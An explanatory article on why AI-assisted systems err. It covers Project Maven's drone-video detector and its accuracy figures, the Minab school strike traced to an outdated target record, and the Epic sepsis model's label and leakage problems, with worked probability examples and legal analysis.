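Project Maven, which the US Defense Department founded in April 2017, began with a simpler task than Lavender and the Gospel, which had to learn who or what counted as an enemy. Maven's models drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and labelled each one. Labels like "truck" are easy to check, so most of Maven's known errors involve unfamiliar surroundings, not disputed labels.

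Project Maven was first meant to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. Allen (2017) describes staff counting cars and people and typing the totals into spreadsheets. Experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake, and counting cars seemed to qualify. But Allen warned that the same footage could be used to decide whether someone was taking part in hostilities and could be attacked. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme in 2026, says that targeting was the intention from the start, despite public denials. Maven has since grown into the platform that US forces used in planning strikes on Iran.

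### How the detector works

By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. For this kind of model, called an object detector, a labeller typically draws a box around each object and picks its category. The trained detector then proposes many possible boxes in each new image, scores each one for every category, and keeps those that score above a threshold.

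A detector can draw a box where there is no object, which lowers its precision (the share of its boxes that contain real objects), or miss an object, which lowers its recall (the share of real objects it finds). Suppose some footage contains 100 vehicles. One detector draws 150 boxes, 90 of them on vehicles, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. Another draws 60 boxes, all on vehicles, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. Someone could describe either as "60% accurate", although the first raises 60 false alarms and the second misses 40 vehicles.

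Manson told Hendrix that the early models assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered. If a detector finds a car in 60% of frames, and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box will be missing from about 12 frames every second. Software can reduce the flicker by linking the boxes from one frame to the next, but this doesn't help when the detector mistakes a rock for a car in every frame.

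The team also had to decide whether the software should mark a detected person with a box or cover them with a blob, which might hide whatever they had on their shoulder.

### The accuracy figures

The first trials went better than the team had feared, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After a few days, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. The team updated it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said the location differed from the training video, with, for example, more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that the team hadn't seen in certain videos.

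Accounts differ about where Maven was trialled and where its training video came from. Government Executive places both in the Middle East. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, and that the first models were trained on thousands of hours of video from Somalia.

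Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. A contractor later helped them to use it, and during a live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. If the models really had trained on Somali video, unfamiliar terrain can't fully explain the errors. The flicker and the difficulty of connecting the software to old military computers probably explain why operators stopped using it, but not the errors.

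Manson also gives lower accuracy figures for the first generation of models, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports as below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays the best-known comparison with people, from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which put Maven at about 60% and human analysts at 84%. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape.

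| Conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| First trials, 2017 | About 60% |
| Same trials after six updates | About 80% |
| Early use in Somalia | Under half of detections correct |
| First-generation models in new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| 2024 comparison | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts |

These figures come from different tasks and probably different measures, so they don't form a trend. The 80% describes a model that the team had just spent a week adjusting to one location, so it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy at the next one. The 84% for humans applies only to images that someone looks at. Allen reports that nobody ever looked at most of the drone data, and even a mediocre detector finds objects in that footage that would otherwise be missed.

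The figures are also old by the standards of computer vision, and more recent official statements mostly concern speed. Airwars quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the agency that had taken over much of Maven, as putting the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds. Although speed is much easier to measure than quality, a sergeant major in the US Army's V Corps credits such systems with both faster and better decisions in DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*.

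### Why a new place lowers accuracy

A detector learns partly from the surroundings of the objects in its training images. If most trucks in the training video stood on pale sand, the detector may identify a truck by its dark rectangular shape and hard shadow against a light background. The same truck on wet earth or under trees lacks that contrast, so the detector may miss it. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things known to hinder Maven.

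The camera's position also affects how an object looks. A car 4.5 metres long is 45 pixels long in the image if each pixel spans 10 centimetres of ground, but only 9 if each spans 50. From directly above, a pickup looks like a rectangle with an open back, while from a low angle its doors and wheels are visible. A dirty lens can matter too. Manson told Hendrix that in later tests at sea, spray sometimes made the software lose track of a ship.

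People and vehicles also look different from one region to another. A model trained where most men wear trousers may have learned to look for two legs, which a long robe hides. A motor tricycle loaded with firewood may look like nothing in the training data, but the model must still assign it to a category or ignore it. Camouflage makes recognition harder too. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapons maker who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

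Allen notes that training images have to cover different altitudes, view angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. Five altitudes, four angles, four kinds of light, six terrains and three seasons, for example, make 1,440 combinations. If the first 150,000 images had been spread evenly, each combination would have had about 104, and many of those might have been near-identical frames from a single flight.

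Public benchmarks show the same effect under controlled conditions. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained models to sort satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Average accuracy was about 60% on unseen images from the training years and 53% on the later ones. Accuracy on the later images was lowest in Africa, at about 32%, which the worldwide average does not show. Current models do better on such tests, but GZERO Media (2026) still lists failure in unfamiliar environments among the limits of military AI.

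When a model performs poorly in a new place, the usual remedy is to retrain it on local images. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in early 2022 Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US forces gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the models overnight, and began to find the Russian tanks in the long column heading for Kyiv. Retraining worked because analysts could recognise tanks in the new images and label them correctly. More data from Gaza would not have helped Lavender in the same way, because the people labelling the data used "Hamas operative" too loosely.

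### Confidence that stays high

A fall in accuracy would do less harm if the model's confidence fell with it. Often it doesn't, partly because of how a classifier calculates its output. The model adds up the evidence for a category into a number z, and then converts z into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model has learned that strong contrast with the ground indicates a vehicle. Trucks on sand typically get a score z of 3.5, which gives a probability p of 0.97. A dark rock on snow has twice the contrast, which raises z to 7 and p to 0.999. The model therefore assigns the rock a higher probability of being a vehicle than it assigned to almost any truck in training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved more generally that the confidence of a common type of neural network can become arbitrarily high far from the training data.

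Adjusting a model's confidence scores before it is used gives limited protection. Engineers can calibrate a model by rescaling its outputs until they match its accuracy on held-back images, but those images normally come from the same places as the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and similar distortions. Calibration generally worsened as the distortion increased, and rescaling on clean images did not work well on distorted ones.

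Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained models, did best in most of their tests, and about five models gave much of the benefit. Five detectors might score a truck on sand at 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, which averages to 0.97. For the rock on snow they might output 0.99, 0.95, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.41, because each has learned slightly different patterns. The average is 0.70, and the wide spread is a further sign that the detection may be wrong. Averaging restores some of the uncertainty missing from a single model's score, but it fails if all five models learned the same shortcut from the same footage.

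Another approach is to add an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far an image lies from the training data and flags it if it is too far. This shows the analyst when to distrust the classifier but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. After the first snowfall, the detector might flag every frame, and people would probably start ignoring it. It also can't help when the image is familiar but the question put to the classifier is wrong. For example, images of a white pickup carrying farmers and a white pickup carrying fighters may both lie well within the training data.

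The published accuracy figures for Maven don't include how confident the software was when it made mistakes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was overconfident or merely inaccurate.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

None of these figures measures harm to civilians. Shabibi's investigation, which also appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived. Bot Mutiny summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

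| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

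The higher rate could also be due to chance. About 9 of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five) were harmful. With numbers that small, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of harmful strikes runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

The number of strikes clearly rose, but other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The "before" period ran until December 2017, so it includes about nine months under the looser rules, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the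 stricter rules from the looser ones either.

December 2017 is also a doubtful starting point for the software's influence. If the operators disconnected it soon after it arrived, it is very unlikely to have affected the first strikes of the "after" period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that both military special operations forces and the CIA carried out attacks there, and some of these may never have involved Maven.

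The casualty counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), they were Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a ride with some men to visit relatives. The Americans who carried out the strike had not noticed the child. A good detector might have helped them count the passengers, but unless the military reveals whether Maven was running, nobody can use this strike as evidence for or against it.

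Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reply to advocates who claim that it did. The data also cannot show that the software made each strike more dangerous, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. If Maven increased harm, it more plausibly did so by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes. Palantir, the company behind the current platform, told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

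A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that didn't. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024 a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian in that night's attacks, and an official had said publicly that machine learning helped to identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described.

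### Barisha: a correct detection

One strike in which Maven's role is public took place in October 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

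The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The account of Maven's part in the strike comes from Manson's book, as Shabibi reports it.

If that account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle on the road that people had overlooked, which would count as a success in a test of the software. It was reasonable to worry that a car approaching a raid at night might be bringing reinforcements or a bomb. But to attack the men inside lawfully, the commander still had to verify the target and apply the presumption of civilian status, and the label "vehicle" had no bearing on either.

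If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the attack hit civilians. It could still have been lawful if the commander had made every feasible check and reasonably concluded that they were a threat. Without the review, outsiders can't tell what the commander knew or how much time there was to check.

Better detection can increase this second kind of error. Suppose ten civilian cars pass near a raid, observers notice five, and the commander wrongly judges one in five of the noticed cars to be hostile. The helicopters attack one car. If a detector finds all ten and the commander's judgement is no better, the helicopters attack two, although every detection was correct. A commander would want the detector because it would also find a car bomb that the observers missed. Its effect on civilians depends on whether anyone has the time and information to work out who is in the extra cars.

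## The Minab school strike: an outdated record of a changed site

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during school hours. US forces attacked the building because the US target database still listed it as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. That record was years out of date, whereas Maven had detected the vehicle at Barisha while it was on the road.

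A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that President Trump still said in late June, "I don't think it was us". The use of a Tomahawk missile is strong evidence that the US was responsible, because no other country is known to have used Tomahawks in this war.

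### The building and its record

The school building used to belong to the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) used satellite images to date the inner wall between the two to between February and September 2016, and found that the school also gained an entrance without a security post. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, describes other changes after 2013: the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt beside blue and pink walls. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had an online presence for years.

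The site could still have misled someone in a hurry, since the school and the base shared an outer wall. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Neither fact affects the school's legal protection, because a parent's job does not make a child a target.

Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the database of potential targets that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. The people who prepared the target did not know that it was a school. A US official told Associated Press that an analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among the agencies and staffs involved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report,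 dates the analyst's note to 2019 and says that the tool holding it had no link to the target database.

### Counting the dead

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. *Schools Under Fire* (da Mata and Samimi, 2026) cites the lowest figure, which comes from the Iranian authorities. Airwars spent months matching names to identities and confirmed 157 deaths, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total at no more than 168. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

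American sources have often used higher figures. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. CNN's account of Iranian state media has the highest total, with 168 children and 14 adults. But Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total killed, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' count is the most reliable of these because it is based on identified people, and it makes 168 dead children very unlikely.

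### Three accounts of the failure

The main press accounts all rely on unnamed sources. They agree that the record was out of date but differ over why it still led to a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) appeared on the news site Semafor in March. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays CNN's findings from July. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September.

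| Account | Sources | Main failure | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in satellite images, and missed or failed to record public information about the school | Not to blame, and unlikely to have made this error |
| CNN, July | Three unnamed people | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that target intelligence was out of date | None reported; the targeting software displayed the warnings |
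| Bloomberg, September | Officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon inquiry | An outdated record, a wrong classification and compressed timelines | Maven recommended the site, and heavy reliance on AI contributed |

Later reporting contradicts Semafor's account on one point, since the analyst's note shows that at least one person did recognise the change. Better detection by people or software would therefore not have been enough. The New Arab adds that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes, and that these findings never reached the database either.

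According to CNN's sources, the target-development platform contained repeated alerts to verify old intelligence again, but commanders ignored them for "expediency". Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes this to a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the system did warn that intelligence might be out of date, and people overrode the warning.

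Bloomberg's sources were probably closest to the evidence, since they knew the inquiry's findings, but they may also have had reasons to prefer one explanation, such as shielding a commander or a software programme from blame. The three accounts are mostly compatible. Analysts could have left the record uncorrected, Maven could have passed it on, and commanders could have approved the target despite a warning. The accounts differ mainly on whether the strike would have happened without AI.

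Outsiders cannot settle that without the inquiry's findings. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and in October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Cohen found that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed DIA review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the inquiry was meant to replace this review, but Cohen's sources said the two could have proceeded at the same time.

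### What "Maven recommended" could mean

The image detectors described in the previous section are one part of the Maven Smart System, the platform that US forces used in Iran. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) calls it a data-fusion and decision-support program. It combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, and staff plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging. Albergotti reports that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents within the platform. The platform can also suggest and rank targets.

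A report that Maven recommended the school site therefore leaves open what the software did. There are at least three possibilities:

- It retrieved a stored entry that matched the commander's priorities, such as naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz. A database search can do this without any learned model.
- A language model read the old entry and put the site in a summary or a ranked list.
- An image model examined recent pictures and classified the building as military.

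No public evidence shows that a learned model classified the school from images. What Albergotti's sources said about such targets best fits the retrieval of a stored entry. The base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance, and probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps with unidentified or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would usually have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images only if they noticed something odd.

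A language model may still have processed the entry. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though no public evidence shows that it suggested the school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show how much the human relied on the software.

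Some lawyers think the search for an AI mistake is too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that software can amplify faulty intelligence that it did not create. Just Security similarly suggests that a tool such as Maven might have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan by making it look like the result of confident analysis.

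Suppose the database entry is "naval facility". A language model repeats the phrase in a summary, a ranking program moves the site up because naval facilities have priority, and another program proposes a missile suited to the building. An officer now has three outputs that agree, but they add no new evidence because all three depend on the same entry. A second check of a SKYNET suspect's travel records would have added none for the same reason.

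Paper files could create the same illusion. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. So the laundering argument does not show that AI caused the Minab strike. It is more convincing as an argument about volume, because software that assembles hundreds of strike plans in a day leaves people less time to check where each classification came from.

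### A label with a date

A database entry is a label that someone assigned on a particular date. The label "military" was apparently correct for the Minab building in 2013 and wrong by the end of 2016. In Lavender's training data, by contrast, a civil defence worker recorded as a "Hamas operative" was mislabelled from the start. Rechecking a label after some years can reveal a change of use, but not a definition that was too broad in the first place.

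It is not always obvious whether an old record has become outdated or was wrong from the start. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person told the Washington Post that the target list described the school building as a factory. If it did, and the building had never been a factory, the entry was wrong even before the school opened.

The age of a label can be turned into a probability. If a fraction h of military sites changes to civilian use each year, the chance that a correct label is still correct after t years is

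P(still military) = (1 − h)^t

If each entry had a 1% chance of becoming wrong each year, an invented rate, it would have a 95% chance of still being correct after five years and a 90.4% chance after ten. Of 1,000 ten-year-old entries, about 96 would be wrong. Someone who saw only the word "military" on a screen could not tell which entries were wrong, or that a ten-year-old entry was less reliable than one from last week.

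New evidence can correct an old label only if the system allows for the possibility that the label is wrong. Suppose that every site that changed use became a school, and that a painted playground and a separate street entrance appear at 60% of these schools but only 2% of the sites still in military use. For a ten-year-old entry, Bayes' rule gives

P(military | playground and entrance) = (0.904 × 0.02) / (0.904 × 0.02 + 0.096 × 0.60) ≈ 0.24

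The building is now probably a school. But if the system treats the entry as ground truth, it starts with a probability of 1 instead of 0.904. The second term in the denominator then becomes zero, so the resulting probability is 1 no matter what the imagery shows or how much of it there is.

Outdated labels can also spoil the training of an image classifier. A 2013 picture of the Minab site labelled "military" is still a correct example. But a developer who gives a 2026 picture the same label trains the model to treat a playground and painted walls as signs of a naval base. The date of the picture has to match the date of the label, which is easy to overlook when developers download new images for an existing list of coordinates.

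Testing the model against the same database would hide these errors. On the 1,000 old entries above, a model that read every current image correctly would disagree with 96 and score 90.4%, while one that repeated the database would score 100%. A developer who picked the higher-scoring model would therefore pick the one that marks the schools as military.

Showing the date would be a simple improvement, but it may not be enough. According to CNN, commanders received alerts that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. A warning can also be lost during the process if a summary gives the classification but omits the date. The reader then sees a confident statement, even though the original record included a warning.

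### The law on mistaken attacks

Just Security describes two views of how the law of war's rule of distinction applies to mistaken attacks. On the stricter view, the target must actually be a military objective, so an attack on a working school breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed. The US view allows for good-faith mistakes if the attacker's belief was reasonable given the information available at the time.

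Under the US view, much depends on how carefully the attacker checked the target. Just Security treats a breach of Article 57's duty to verify targets as a separate violation. It finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with that duty, because the building did not move, its new use was visible in unclassified images, and the record was years old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* likewise concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

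A shortage of time is hard to accept as an excuse for leaving a fixed building unchecked, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. The best defence is that feasibility depends on time and resources. A war's opening strikes involve a great many targets, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. But the planners needed to check only the entries they were about to use. If each check took two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or two ten-hour days for a hundred analysts. Those figures are rough, and some sites would have taken much longer.

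The wrong label could also have distorted the proportionality assessment. An officer who believed the building was an empty military facility would have expected few civilian deaths and considered the attack proportionate. In fact, between 170 and 264 pupils were there. A military lawyer reviewing the plan with the same DIA data would have had no reason to object. For this reason, Just Security sees the strike as a failure of the system more than of one person.

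According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room. Associated Press could not verify how many munitions struck the school, and reports that staff began calling parents earlier, when they learned that bombs were falling on Tehran. If there was time to assess the damage between missiles, the duty of constant care may have required someone to check the site again. If all three missiles were launched before the first one landed, the decisive mistake had already been made by then.

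Whether anyone committed a war crime depends on what the people involved knew. In March, Just Security argued that an error caused by stale database entries fell well short of the intent that the Rome Statute requires. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic, because that offence requires only negligence. Amnesty International (2026) said the attack may have been reckless and indiscriminate, in which case it would need to be investigated as a war crime. In September, UN-backed experts found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

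CNN's report about the ignored warnings came out between those assessments. In March, Just Security had judged criminal responsibility for commanders unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. A warning that a record is old is less specific than a warning that the building is a school, so it probably does not prove that a commander knew about the children. It is much better evidence of recklessness, because the commander would have known that the target might have changed and chosen not to find out. The UN experts' conclusion is therefore easier to defend if recklessness is enough, which lawyers dispute.

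*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after civilians die. The Minab case supports that view, at least for individual guilt, because guilt may depend on which warning appeared on whose screen. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) was still examining whether the strike had violated the law. A second part, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), turned to American accountability.

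### Cuts to civilian protection

Some former officials trace the strike partly to staff cuts. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office meant to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced its size after taking charge in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

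The cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in the target record, but they cannot explain the error itself. The analyst's note dates from 2019, and Bryant said the Pentagon already knew its no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. An up-to-date no-strike list would have contained the same coordinates as the target database but with the opposite label, and a simple search could have found the conflict without machine learning. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

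## Hospital algorithms: sepsis alerts and predicted cost as a measure of need

Outsiders cannot check the error rates of any of the military systems described so far. Hospitals also use models to score people, but researchers can look up what later happened to most patients, including those the model passed over. They have done this for two widely used American systems. One warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and the other selects patients for extra care. Much of the trouble with both systems came from the labels.

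### Testing the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on data from three health care organisations. In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which tests a model on people from a place not involved in its development. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

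The usual measure for these models is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

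With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. At that precision of 12%, doctors would have to examine about eight patients to find each real case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Doctors had already recognised many of the flagged sepsis cases. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have sped up treatment in about 7% of all sepsis cases.

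Epic replied that the low threshold had produced extra false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It had, but the threshold of 6 was within the range Epic suggested, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65.

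### Three definitions of sepsis

Epic and the Michigan team reported different figures partly because they labelled sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US federal agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition, but thought that definition was imprecise and of little use to patients.

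In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a later version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions of sepsis, to measure how much the choice of definition affects the model's measured performance.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
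| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Although the model and the patients were the same, more than twice as many cases met one definition of sepsis as met another. Which definition gave the best performance also depended on the measure, because the model's precision was highest under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09, while Michigan's result was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's. The comparison is rough because it involves a newer model, but it suggests that the definition explains some of the original gap and probably not all of it.

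Doctors may disagree about which definition is best, but each is explicit enough for a computer to apply, so researchers can calculate what difference the choice makes. They couldn't do this for "Hamas operative" as Lavender's developers reportedly used the term, because people on the project would first have needed to agree on what it covered.

### Learning from the doctors' suspicions

Timing explains more of the gap. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the model uses those orders as inputs, its score rises, and it appears to have predicted something the doctor already suspected. This problem is known as label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by discarding more and more of the late scores from 77,582 hospital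 stays.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, where a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because records contain less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it did rely on the doctors. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median warning time in two Houston emergency departments was zero minutes.

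A targeting model could have the same fault. If one of its inputs were how often analysts had opened a person's file, it would do very well on past targets, because analysts had opened every target's file. It would do little to help analysts find people they did not already suspect.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula with an ensemble of decision trees, adopted Sepsis-3 as its label, and let each hospital system retrain the model on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 visits at four health systems that had retrained the model. The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its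 precision was 13% to 26%, so most alerts were still false.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, even though both used the same product and had retrained it locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and in their data precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

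The label still has two weaknesses. Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses cases they never noticed or treated. An alert may also prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not risen after the new version arrived. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the check can't exclude an effect that both versions share. Dutta and colleagues provide better evidence, because they ran the model without showing doctors its scores and still measured 0.89.

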